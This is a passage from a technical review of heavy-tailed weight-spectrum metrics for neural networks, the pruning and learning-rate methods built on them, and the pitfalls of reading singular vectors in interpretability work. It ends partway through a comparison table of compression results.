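Models in a published series usually differ in depth, width and training recipe all at once. A contest on predicting how well networks generalise provided a better-controlled collection of image classifiers, with 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the first task and 54 networks trained on photographs of house numbers in the second. The networks came in groups of equal depth, and within a group only training settings varied, such as batch size, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, used this collection to study the two components of weighted alpha separately.

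Within every group, more accurate networks had a smaller average α, as HTSR predicts. In the first task, this also held across all the networks together. But in the second task, more accurate networks had a larger average α when the groups were combined, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that someone trains a shallow and a deep network with the same three settings.

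| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow network, α | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Shallow network, accuracy | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Deep network, α | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Deep network, accuracy | 90% | 92% | 94% |

Within each depth, the correlation between α and accuracy is −1. Over all six networks it is +0.81, because depth raises both. Choosing the network with the lowest α would give 84% accuracy, which is lower than the accuracy of any deep network.

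The spectral norm's trend also reversed, but in the opposite direction. Classical theory bounds a network's error by the size of its weights, so a smaller norm should be better. In the second task, this held across all the networks together, but within the groups the norm either rose with accuracy or showed no trend. Size therefore tracked the effect of depth, while shape tracked the effect of training settings. Martin and Mahoney think weighted alpha works across many models because it combines size and shape.

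Their average leaves out any layer with an α of 8 or more because they consider such a layer either poorly fit or similar to noise. By their own theory, these are the least trained layers. A network with exponents of 3, 3 and 12 would score 3, the same as a network whose three layers all have an exponent of 3.

If α correlates with accuracy among networks that share an architecture and a dataset and differ only in training settings, it can help in choosing among them. The correlation doesn't provide a threshold that applies to other architectures. It also doesn't show that lowering α would improve a network, because weight decay or batch size could affect both α and accuracy. Testing whether lowering α helps requires an intervention, such as tuning layers according to their α values.

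### The same metrics on newer weights

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison, first on the original weights and then on the weights available in May 2026 from torchvision, a standard library of vision models. The table gives Spearman correlations with ImageNet accuracy across all the models in each row. Free energy is a metric they introduced. The predicted correlation is negative for every metric.

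| Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha | α | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG, ResNet and DenseNet | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Current, no dropout before the last layer | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
| Current, dropout before the last layer | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Current vision transformers | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

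Weighted alpha did well on the original weights, though no better than the norms. On the current weights of models without dropout before the last layer, the correlations of all three metrics had the wrong sign. Some of this could be Simpson's paradox, since each row pools several architectures. But the correlation between weighted alpha and accuracy also weakened within a single family, the ResNets, from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights are so heavily optimised that they are in some sense over-regularised. If so, the metric depends on training recipes that are no longer in use.

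Plain α correlated with model quality in the wrong direction in three of the four rows, so it can't be used to rank published vision models in general. This doesn't contradict the contest result, which concerned networks of equal depth.

According to Wilson and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that tail metrics predicted the quality of language models well, but that the Frobenius norm's relation to quality was the reverse of that in the original vision models.

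Martin or Mahoney co-wrote all of these tests of α, and most use Martin's WeightWatcher software. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, especially on models trained after the metric was fixed. But Mahoney also co-wrote the paper with the least favourable results, those on the current weights, so hostility towards the theory can't explain them.

### A free energy from the final layer

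Wilson and colleagues derived their metric from Bayesian statistics. They divide a network into its features (the activations that reach the last layer) and the last layer's weights. They ask how probable the training answers would be if the features were fixed and the last layer's weights were drawn at random. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this probability, so good features should have a low free energy.

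Computing it would normally require the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the network solves a regression problem and reproduces every training answer exactly, and that its last layer has the smallest weights that can do so. The last-layer weights then contain everything needed to compare the features of models trained on the same data. For a last layer with m outputs and squared singular values λ₁ to λₘ, the free energy becomes

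F = (g/2) × average of λᵢ − ½ × average of ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/g)

where g sets how strongly the random draw favours small weights. The value of g that minimises F is 1 divided by the average λᵢ, and substituting it gives

F = 1.42 + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of λᵢ / geometric mean of λᵢ)

This version measures how uneven the spectrum is. Squared singular values of 2.5 and 2.5 add nothing to the constant, values of 4 and 1 add 0.11, and values of 4.9 and 0.1 add 0.64. The smallest singular values have a large effect because they lower the geometric mean, whereas a fit of α ignores them.

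Lower free energy correlated with higher accuracy (−0.71) in current torchvision models, excluding vision transformers and models with dropout before the last layer. The metric failed on both excluded groups. In the VGG models, which use dropout, the correlation was +0.81, so lower free energy went with lower accuracy. Wilson and colleagues offer reasons for both failures but did not predict them.

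For language models, the correlation was measured in two series of six models each. It was −0.66 for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, and −0.77 for Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. With only six models, chance alone would give correlations at least this strong in the predicted direction about 9% and 5% of the time, respectively. Larger models in a series usually score higher, so model size would be a natural baseline, but the paper does not compare the tail with size as a predictor.

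These models also violate the assumptions, because language models do not reproduce their training text exactly and have more possible outputs than features. Wilson and colleagues therefore use a variant of the formula. Strictly, this variant can only compare models with the same number of features, but the number of features varies within these series. They acknowledge both this limitation and the restriction to regression.

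The correlation during training is much higher, but partly because of the choice of g. In a ResNet50 trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), free energy and test error had correlations of 0.93 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. The researchers had set 1/g to the average λᵢ at the epoch with the lowest test error. If a spectrum keeps its shape and changes only in size, F is lowest when the average λᵢ equals 1/g, so the free energy tends to reach its minimum where the test error does. When they recalculated g at every epoch without using test data, the correlation was very poor. For two Pythia models the correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and either choice of g worked. This is better evidence, although many quantities that change steadily during training would also correlate with a falling loss.

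The paper's explanation for why heavy tails help has a similar difficulty. It models the spectrum with the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur law and proves that, with the average λᵢ at its best value, the free energy falls as κ rises. Wilson and colleagues describe a larger κ as a heavier tail, which holds when the other parameters stay fixed. Here, however, one of them rises with κ to keep the average constant, so the variance of the λᵢ is proportional to 1 + 2/κ and the spectrum narrows as κ rises. In the limit it becomes the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law of random weights, as an appendix confirms. A trained network can't reach that limit, because random weights would not fit the training data. The theory therefore favours spectra as close to that of random weights as fitting the data allows, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavier tails are better.

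### Why 2 might be the ideal exponent

SETOL, Martin and Hinrichs's theory, offers another explanation, which *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) summarises. The theory approximates a network's accuracy on new data as a product of one contribution per layer. It treats each layer's trained matrix as a teacher and considers all the student matrices that could reproduce the teacher's outputs. Rewriting the problem in terms of the students' correlations instead of their weights turns it into a known integral over random matrices. For a large layer, and in a high-temperature approximation, the result depends on the trained matrix only through its singular values.

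The calculation covers only a subspace of leading directions. Martin rescales the squared singular values so that they average 1, then keeps the directions with the largest values, taking enough of them that the values multiply to about 1. If the rescaled values are 3, 1.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the first four multiply to about 1.01, so the subspace has four dimensions. This trace-log condition comes from requiring that the change of variables preserve volume. Martin likens it to one step of the renormalization group, physicists' method for describing a system at successively coarser scales.

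Martin reports that in the best-trained layers, this subspace begins where the fitted power-law tail begins, and α is close to 2. He says that SETOL derives the trace-log condition, while the value of 2 is an empirical finding with supporting arguments. One argument uses the sum of squared singular values. Under a power law, those between x and 2x contribute an amount proportional to x^(2−α), so every doubling contributes equally at α = 2. At α = 3, each doubling contributes half as much as the one before. Below 2, the contributions grow, so a few extreme values dominate the sum. Martin argues that a layer learns best at this boundary, where it uses as many components as possible before a few dominate and make it overfit its training sample.

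An exponent of 2 is mathematically special for an ideal power law, but that doesn't show that accuracy peaks there. Real layers are finite and often have truncated tails, so the sum stays finite whatever the exponent, and there is no sharp boundary at 2. Even a square matrix of pure noise can give an exponent close to 2.

### Late collapse after grokking

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) tested the prediction that an α below 2 indicates overfitting. They trained two networks far longer than earlier grokking studies had. The first, a three-layer MLP with 200 units per hidden layer, learned to classify handwritten digits from only 1,000 images and trained for 10 million steps without weight decay. The second, a one-layer transformer, learned addition modulo 113.

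Both networks fitted their training data, later generalised, and then got worse on new examples while still classifying every training example correctly. Prakash and Martin call this last phase anti-grokking. In their abstract, they describe a fall to chance, but the MLP ended at about 50% accuracy on a task where chance is 10%, and chance on the transformer's task is less than 1%.

| | Before generalising | At its best | After the collapse |
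|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MLP, traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Transformer, test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Transformer, average α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Transformer, traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the MLP, α behaved roughly as predicted, although its average at peak accuracy was 2.9, not 2. Prakash and Martin call α an early warning but also report that it dropped below 2 just after accuracy fell. In the transformer, α rose during the collapse and ended close to its value before the network had generalised. Four of the transformer's eight matrices had exponents below 2 when accuracy was 97%, and none did after the collapse. Prakash and Martin warn that the fits are unreliable in the collapsed transformer and argue that it had overfitted in every phase. But if it had overfitted even at 97% accuracy, an exponent below 2 does not distinguish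 a good network from a bad one.

Their main signal is instead the "correlation trap". To find traps, they shuffle a matrix's entries and count the eigenvalues that still lie well beyond the noise edge. A few very large weights can cause traps. In the MLP's first layer, for instance, one weight reached −14.78 while most stayed near zero. Traps appeared in both networks only with the collapse. They also appeared in an MLP with weight decay, whose accuracy fell only slightly, so their presence alone doesn't show how serious the damage is.

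For the MLP, Prakash and Martin compared their signals with four others: the overall weight norm, the share of inactive neurons, the entropy of the weights' absolute values, and how much the output changes when 10% of the weights are set to zero. They report that none of these clearly identified the collapse. The share of inactive neurons, for example, rose through every phase, so no single value marked the collapse. But in a second MLP run with a different initial scale, the weight norm was 17.5 before generalisation, 16.8 during it and 27.6 after the collapse, which sets the last phase apart. Prakash and Martin did not test the largest absolute weight, which might detect the same extreme weights without shuffling or fitting.

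The extreme weights could also come from the optimizer. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it can keep taking sizeable steps after the gradients have become tiny. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent would show whether the collapse depends on this scaling.

Prakash and Martin also found many layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest these layers may harm performance in unpredictable ways, but they did not measure any such harm.

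## Engineering trials: setting pruning, learning rate and weight decay by layer

Since 2023, several groups have tested whether a network improves when each layer is pruned or trained according to its α. They take a high α as a sign that a layer has learned little, so they prune more of its weights, give it a higher learning rate or apply stronger weight decay. Another group added a penalty to the training loss to make the tails heavier.

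### One rule for three settings

The methods for pruning, learning rates and weight decay all use the same linear rule. It multiplies a base value by

s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (αᵢ − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)

where α_min and α_max are the lowest and highest exponents in the network, and s₁ and s₂ are the factors that those two layers receive.

Suppose three layers of equal size have exponents of 2.5, 3.5 and 5, and the aim is 70% sparsity (70% of the weights set to zero). With s₁ = 0.7 and s₂ = 1.3, the factors are 0.7, 0.94 and 1.3. They average 0.98, so multiplying each by 0.7/0.98 gives a mean sparsity of 70%. The layers lose 50%, 67% and 93% of their weights, which leaves the first with seven times as many weights as the third. With a base learning rate of 0.1 and factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the same exponents would give learning rates of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.15.

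Only the relative positions of the exponents matter. Values of 3.00, 3.04 and 3.10 would produce the same settings as values spread much further apart in the same proportions, even though differences of 0.04 or 0.06 could easily be estimation error. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, count this as an advantage, because a method that overestimates every exponent by the same factor leaves the settings unchanged. For the same reason, these trials do not test whether 2 is the ideal exponent or whether values up to 6 are healthy.

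### Pruning language models

*AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages α over the matrices in each transformer block and uses the average to set one sparsity for the whole block. A separate pruning method, such as Wanda or SparseGPT, then chooses which weights to remove. Wanda ranks weights by their size and the size of the inputs they multiply. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain.

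The strongest baseline was OWL, which sets each layer's sparsity from the share of its activations that are unusually large, without using spectra. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text after pruning to 70% sparsity with Wanda.

| Model | Unpruned | Uniform | OWL | AlphaPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 85.77 | 24.57 | 23.86 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 54.03 | 17.17 | 14.21 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 15.17 | 8.61 | 7.86 |
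| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 10.56 | 8.52 | 7.83 |

On the seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models in the study, OWL achieved 75% to 99% of AlphaPruning's improvement over uniform pruning, so most of the gain does not require α. At 60% sparsity, OWL was slightly ahead on LLaMA-7B (9.35 against 9.47, where lower is better). On LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, average accuracy on seven tasks was 56.7% with uniform pruning, 57.2% with OWL, 57.6% with AlphaPruning and 67.1% without pruning.

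The abstract also claims "reasonable perplexity" for LLaMA-7B at 80% sparsity. Without further training, the pruned model's perplexity was 699 with Wanda and 82 with SparseGPT, which makes it hardly usable. Light fine-tuning reduced the SparseGPT version's perplexity to 18.5, but it also reduced the uniformly pruned version's to 20.1, so little of AlphaPruning's advantage remained.

Some unequal allocations don't help, though. Lu and colleagues used other properties of the weights in the same rule to prune LLaMA-7B to 70% sparsity.

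| Property used in the rule | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform) | 85.77 | 26.30 |
| Spectral norm | 246.84 | 29.01 |
| Frobenius norm | 59.82 | 24.95 |
| Stable rank | 41.24 | 24.91 |
| Entropy of the spectrum | 41.15 | 22.02 |
| Weighted alpha | 27.60 | 20.02 |
| α | 23.86 | 18.54 |

The measures of spectral shape did better than the two norms, and α did best. This is good evidence that α ranks these layers usefully. The comparison is a little unfair to the norms, because the same rule always prunes layers with higher values more, so a norm that ranked the layers correctly but in reverse would look useless. In the vision transformer DeiT-S at 60% sparsity, the Frobenius norm achieved about four fifths of α's improvement over uniform pruning, but in the larger ViT-L it did worse than uniform pruning.

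OWL and AlphaPruning both generally prune early layers lightly and late layers heavily. A fixed schedule that raises sparsity with depth would need neither activations nor exponents, but it is not among the seven rival rules that Lu and colleagues describe. The trial therefore doesn't show how much using α improves on using a layer's position alone.

Rank truncation favours the opposite allocation. When Lu and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B by dropping small singular values, they got better results by cutting the heavy-tailed layers more rather than less. This is hard to explain if a heavy tail simply means that a layer holds more of what the model has learned, because pruning and truncation should then both work better when they spare that layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ in what they damage. Truncation keeps the largest singular values, which hold most of the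 total in a heavy-tailed layer, whereas deleting individual weights disturbs the whole spectrum. If so, α predicts how a layer responds to a particular kind of damage, which is not the same as how well the layer is trained.

### Learning rates in image classifiers

TempBalance, the method of Zhou and colleagues, recomputes α after every pass through the data and gives layers with a high α a higher learning rate. They tested it with ResNet, VGG and WideResNet classifiers on four datasets of small images, using five random seeds per setting. It gave higher accuracy than ordinary stochastic gradient descent in every setting. It also gave higher accuracy than a penalty on each layer's largest singular value in all but two cases, VGG19 and ResNet34 on CIFAR-100.

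In two comparisons, α worked better than some plausible alternatives for setting each layer's learning rate. TempBalance, which uses α, beat LARS on CIFAR-100. LARS sets each layer's rate from the ratio of its weight norm to its gradient norm. Accuracy also fell when Zhou and colleagues replaced α in TempBalance with the spectral norm or with weighted alpha. Using α added about 6% to the training time of a ResNet18. The main experiments do not include a control with the α values shuffled among layers, which would show how much the result depends on giving each layer the rate its own α implies.

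### Weight decay in language models

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to individual matrices while training LLaMA-type models from scratch. It gave stronger weight decay to matrices with a high α, mostly in the MLPs, and weaker decay to those with a low α, mostly query and key matrices. It recomputed each matrix's α every 500 updates.

The factors ranged from 0.67 to 3 or 5, so many matrices probably received more decay than they would under a uniform setting with the same base value. The fairest comparison is therefore between each method's best result. For a model with 60 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens, the best perplexity fell from 32.39 to 31.56 (2.6%). For the largest model, with 1 billion parameters and 8.9 billion tokens, it fell from 14.66 to 14.55 (0.8%).

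The gain in small models is not due to chance. With 135 million parameters and a base decay of 0.000005, six runs averaged 23.12 under uniform decay and 22.54 under AlphaDecay, and each average had a standard deviation of 0.03. But some of the gain can be achieved without the spectrum. When He and colleagues set each matrix's decay from the size of its gradient instead of its α, they obtained 52% to 72% of the improvement, depending on the base decay.

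AlphaDecay lowered the exponents of the MLP matrices but raised those of the attention matrices, so the better model had lighter tails in its attention layers. The claim that heavier tails are better would not predict this either. The AlphaDecay paper concludes that balance between matrices is what matters. This is harder to test than the original claim, because the method changes the balance and the amount of decay at the same time.

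### Learning rates in language models

*One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adapts TempBalance to language models as LLR (layerwise learning rate). Every matrix gets at least the base rate, and those with the highest exponents get five times that rate. The method updates the rates only during the first fifth of training, since the exponents change little afterwards, and it moves to each new rate gradually. The table gives perplexity for LLaMA-type models trained with AdamW.

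| Parameters | Training tokens | Uniform rate | LLR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.5 billion | 21.94 | 20.30 | 7.5% |
| 135 million | 3 billion | 17.86 | 17.03 | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 12.96 | 12.71 | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 | 1.8% |
| 3 billion | 30 billion | 9.02 | 8.86 | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 8.70 | 8.67 | 0.3% |

LLR also helped with Muon, lowering the 135-million-parameter model's best perplexity from 16.51 to 16.00. A higher average learning rate does not explain the gains at this size, because doubling the uniform rate made perplexity slightly worse and multiplying it by five made training fail.

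The headline claim of training up to 1.5 times faster comes from the models with 135 and 350 million parameters. After 3 and 7 billion tokens respectively, LLR matched or beat the training loss that a uniform rate reached after 4.5 and 10.5 billion. The gain was much smaller in the longest run, where LLR lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's final perplexity by only 0.03 relative to a uniform rate. Going from 20 to 100 billion tokens under the uniform rate lowered it by 1.07. If perplexity falls steadily with the logarithm of the token count, LLR's advantage is therefore worth about 5% more tokens, compared with 50% in the smaller models. LLR still raised average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks from 51.2% to 51.9% in that run, and from 48.6% to 50.6% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

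He and colleagues also reran the earlier methods. At 135 million parameters, AlphaDecay reached 17.35 and TempBalance 17.19, so both beat the uniform setting again. The TempBalance result is more independent, because the LLR and AlphaDecay papers share several authors. At 60 million parameters, however, TempBalance achieved only about a quarter of LLR's gain. The rest must come from LLR's other features. One of these has little to do with spectra, since it always gives the embedding and output matrices the highest rate, whatever their exponents. LLR did noticeably worse without it. A uniform rate for everything except those two matrices would be a simple and informative baseline.

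### Matrix shape as a rival explanation

The LLR paper tests its rule against two controls, random rates and an inverted rule that gives the lowest exponents the highest rates.

| Parameters | Uniform | Random | Inverted | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 17.86 | 17.97 | 27.18 | 17.03 |
| 350 million | 12.96 | 13.12 | 20.98 | 12.71 |
| 1 billion | 9.77 | 9.82 | 15.64 | 9.59 |

Random rates did slightly worse than a uniform rate, and inverting the rule did much worse. The gain therefore depends on which matrices get the higher rates, although He and colleagues do not explain how they chose the random rates. Lu and colleagues had also found that an inverted pruning rule did worse than uniform pruning in fully connected image classifiers.

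This does not show that the exponents have to come from training. LLR and AlphaDecay both estimate α from the larger half of the squared singular values. For pure noise, this gives about 2.1 for a square attention matrix and about 3.0 for a matrix with the proportions of these models' MLP layers, about 2.7 to 1. Embedding matrices are much further from square and would give still higher values. The three types of matrix rank in the same order in the trained models, and they already did at the first training step, when the weights were still almost entirely random.

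In practice, then, both methods may largely follow a fixed rule that treats attention matrices differently from MLP and embedding matrices. Such a rule could work well for reasons unrelated to tails. The random control can't rule this out, because random rates ignore the type of matrix as well as its exponent. A better control would shuffle the exponents only among matrices of the same type, so that the MLPs as a group kept their higher rates. If perplexity stayed the same, the individual exponents would not be helping.

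There is some evidence that α carries information beyond a matrix's shape. AlphaPruning averages α within each block, and every block of a LLaMA model contains the same set of matrix shapes, so shape cannot explain the differences between blocks. When Lu and colleagues instead set each matrix's sparsity from its own exponent, perplexity with Wanda rose from 23.86 to 58.71, as one might expect if shape were distorting the comparison. The better results with FARMS's shape-corrected exponents support the same conclusion. But neither result shows how much of the gains from AlphaDecay and LLR depends on this information.

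### Training with a penalty on light tails

All of these methods use α to choose some other setting. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to testing whether heavy tails improve generalisation, because they added a measure of the tail to the training loss:

loss + c × Σ α log λ₁

The sum runs over the layers, λ₁ is a layer's largest squared singular value, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses weighted alpha, so training can lower it by making the tail heavier or by making λ₁ smaller. With α fixed at 3, for example, reducing λ₁ from 100 to 10 halves a layer's contribution. An improvement could therefore come from smaller weights, as with ordinary weight decay.

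A second penalty uses the stable rank, which is the cleaner test because it does not change when all the weights shrink together. This penalty favors spectra in which one singular value dominates. Such spectra are related to heavy-tailed ones but are not the same, since a single outlier above a noise bulk would also qualify. The table shows accuracy on new images. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

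| Penalty | Small network, KMNIST | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19% | 54.97% | 92.65% |
| Weight decay | 89.44% | 55.56% | 93.15% |
| Weighted alpha | 89.60% | 55.72% | 93.04% |
| Stable rank | 89.48% | 55.82% | 93.19% |
| Fréchet prior | 89.64% | 55.45% | 93.07% |

Every penalty beat no penalty, but weight decay is the more relevant baseline. In ResNet18, the stable-rank penalty was 0.04 percentage points ahead of weight decay, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.09, so the two are indistinguishable. The lead of 0.26 points in the small network on CIFAR-10 is more convincing. Even there, Xiao and colleagues had several heavy-tailed penalties to choose from, and they varied the strength of these penalties between experiments but always set weight decay to 0.0005.

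The Fréchet prior, named after the distribution that the largest eigenvalue of a heavy-tailed random matrix follows, adds λ₁^(−α) to the loss. For a fixed α, this term falls as λ₁ grows, so it pushes the largest singular value up, while weighted alpha pushes it down. (Xiao and colleagues used the cumulative distribution instead of the density, which would add a term that pushes λ₁ down.) On KMNIST, the two penalties reached almost the same accuracy, 89.64% and 89.60%. They push the top of the spectrum in opposite directions, so they are unlikely to have helped by giving it the same shape. A more direct test would hold the total size of the weights fixed, train networks towards several values of α, and check whether accuracy varies with the exponent that each network actually reaches.

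## Constructed cases in which singular vectors mislead

It is hard to tell whether a plausible singular vector of a trained weight matrix matches anything the network uses, because the network's true mechanisms are unknown. If we build a matrix by hand from chosen mechanisms, we can compare them with the components that the SVD returns. A mechanism here is a rule of the form "the more the input points along a, the more the output points along b", which is a rank-one matrix baᵀ multiplied by a strength. The examples are tiny, but the same problems arise in matrices of any size.

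### Nearly equal singular values

The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) has its singular vectors along the axes. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries changes the singular values only slightly, to 1.006 and 0.984, but turns the singular vectors by about 32 degrees. If the second diagonal entry were 0.5 instead of 0.99, the same change would turn them by only about 1 degree. The angle depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values, and the Davis–Kahan theorem uses this ratio to bound the angle for symmetric matrices like these.

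A commenter on Millidge and Black's post raised this problem. The post's plot for one OV matrix seemed to show nearly all the singular values at either about 10 or about 0. If so, only the space spanned by the leading vectors would be well defined, and the individual vectors would be close to arbitrary. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because the sharp drop after the 64th value dominated its logarithmic scale. They replotted the first 64 values, which fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbours.

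If the values start near 10, neighbours differ by about 4%, which is more than enough to protect against rounding errors but may not be enough if a little more training would change the matrix by a similar amount. Clear gaps between singular values are also not evidence that the vectors mean anything, because repulsion keeps the singular values of pure noise apart too.

Small weight changes mix singular vectors more easily in larger matrices. In the 4,096 by 1,024 noise matrix from the earlier examples, the 1,024 singular values lie between 0.64 and 1.92, so the average gap between them is only 0.00125. Random changes of about 0.001 to each weight, a twentieth of the weights' standard deviation, would thoroughly mix a typical singular vector with its neighbours.

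The remedy is to treat vectors with close singular values as a group and interpret only the space they span. This works if a clear gap separates the group from the rest of the spectrum, but many spectra decline smoothly and have no natural cutoff. One can also compare two late checkpoints of the same model and interpret only the vectors that appear in both.

### Mechanisms that are not perpendicular

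Suppose that one mechanism reads a "dog" direction and promotes "bark", while another reads a "wolf" direction and promotes "howl". The two input directions are 60 degrees apart, because dogs and wolves are similar, and the two output directions are perpendicular. If both mechanisms have strength 1, the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), and its singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The component with singular value 1.22 reads the sum of the two input directions and promotes both words equally. The component with singular value 0.71 reads their difference and promotes one word while suppressing the other.

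Neither piece is one of the mechanisms, yet both would produce readable word lists. A researcher might label the larger piece "canine sounds" and delete the smaller one, which accounts for only a quarter of the sum of squared entries. Before the deletion, a "dog" input gives "bark" a score of 1 and "howl" 0.5, while a "wolf" input gives "bark" 0.5 and "howl" 1. Afterwards, both inputs give both words 0.75, so the output no longer depends on which animal was the input.

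Checking the vectors for stability would not reveal this problem, because the two singular values are far apart. The vectors are wrong because the SVD always returns perpendicular input directions, and the mechanisms' input directions are not perpendicular.

When one mechanism dominates, the singular vectors match it more closely, and most of the error falls on the weaker mechanism. If the dog mechanism has strength 3 and the wolf mechanism still has strength 1, the first input direction is within 3 degrees of "dog". The second has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 33 degrees away from "wolf".

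Allowing pieces that are not perpendicular removes the constraint but creates another difficulty. If the columns of B are the output directions and the rows of A are the input directions, then

W = BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

for any invertible matrix M of the right size. There are infinitely many exact decompositions, and the weights alone cannot favour one without a further assumption. A common choice is that each input should need only a few pieces. Texts that mention dogs but not wolves would then help to separate the two mechanisms, but if the animals always appeared together, the data would not help.

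### More features than dimensions

When features are in superposition, the singular value decomposition has fewer components than there are features. For example, three features could have output directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The matrix that maps the features to the plane has columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). It has two singular values, both 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are a valid pair of left singular vectors.

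Software will still return one particular pair. If it returns the two axes, the corresponding input directions are (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and (0, 0.71, −0.71). These look like a contrast between the first feature and the other two, and a contrast between the second and the third. Another equally valid pair includes a contrast between the second feature and the other two. The matrix treats all three features alike, so any such interpretation comes from the software's arbitrary choice of pair.

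*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that learn arrangements of this kind. They compress a list of features with a matrix W and then try to recover it as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same model as a test case. The columns of W can form regular polygons. The true mechanisms are matrices that each contain one column of W and zeros elsewhere, because the network uses a column only when the corresponding feature is active.

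The three-feature example shows why a network might end up with this arrangement. With b at zero and only the first feature active, WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two features are active together, the network returns only half of each, but this adds little error on average if it rarely happens. Deleting the singular piece along the second axis leaves the first feature intact, but the other two now produce the same output, (0, 0.25, 0.25), even though all three features are equally important.

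Weights can mislead even when the feature directions are known. A researcher can measure the connection between two features by reading the weights along both directions, which gives what *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls a virtual weight. In the example, the virtual weight between any two different features is −0.5, although the network is supposed to copy each feature without affecting the others. The −0.5 reflects only the angle between the two directions.

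According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, any method that can list all the features solves superposition. For weights, the main candidates are parameter decompositions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version, which looks for components that add up to the trained weights, with only a few needed for each input. The components can outnumber the dimensions and need not be perpendicular. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses rank-one components and learns which of them can be switched off at random, so it needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. A 2026 version tests the components by deleting combinations chosen to be difficult.

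These methods have recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including models with superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, demonstrations so far cover only models of up to about 100 million parameters. The methods also need training data and an optimisation run, whereas an SVD needs only the matrix.

### Inputs that hardly use the strongest direction

Suppose a diagonal matrix has entries 10 and 1, and its inputs have mean zero, with variance 0.0001 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first piece contributes 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the variance of the output, and the second contributes 1. Truncating to rank one keeps only the first piece, which preserves 99% of the sum of squared weights but loses 99% of the output's variance. For the same reason, attention scores can have a much lower effective rank than the QK matrix that produces them.

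Activation-weighted SVD corrects the ranking. It runs sample text through the model, collects the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and finds a matrix S such that SSᵀ = XXᵀ. It then decomposes WS instead of W, drops the smallest singular values, and multiplies the result by S⁻¹. In the example, averaging XXᵀ over the sample gives an S with 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal. WS then has singular values 0.1 and 1, so truncation keeps the piece with the larger effect on the output. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proved in *SVD-LLM* that dropping one singular value of WS causes an output error of exactly that size, and that the squared errors add up when several are dropped. The Eckart–Young guarantee therefore applies to the layer's outputs on the sample text instead of to its weights.

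*ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, scales each input channel by the square root of its average absolute value. This can undercorrect. In the example, with normally distributed inputs, both pieces would get a strength of 0.89, even though one contributes a hundred times as much as the other to the output's variance. Scaling channels separately also ignores correlations between them. Wang and colleagues give a case where dropping a singular value of 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

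### What the weighting is worth in compression

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after compression to equal size. The first column of results comes from Wang and colleagues, and the second comes from *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*. That paper did not test plain SVD, and KFAC-SVD is its own method.

| Method | LLaMA-7B, 80% of parameters | Llama-3-8B, 90% of parameters |
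|---|---|---|
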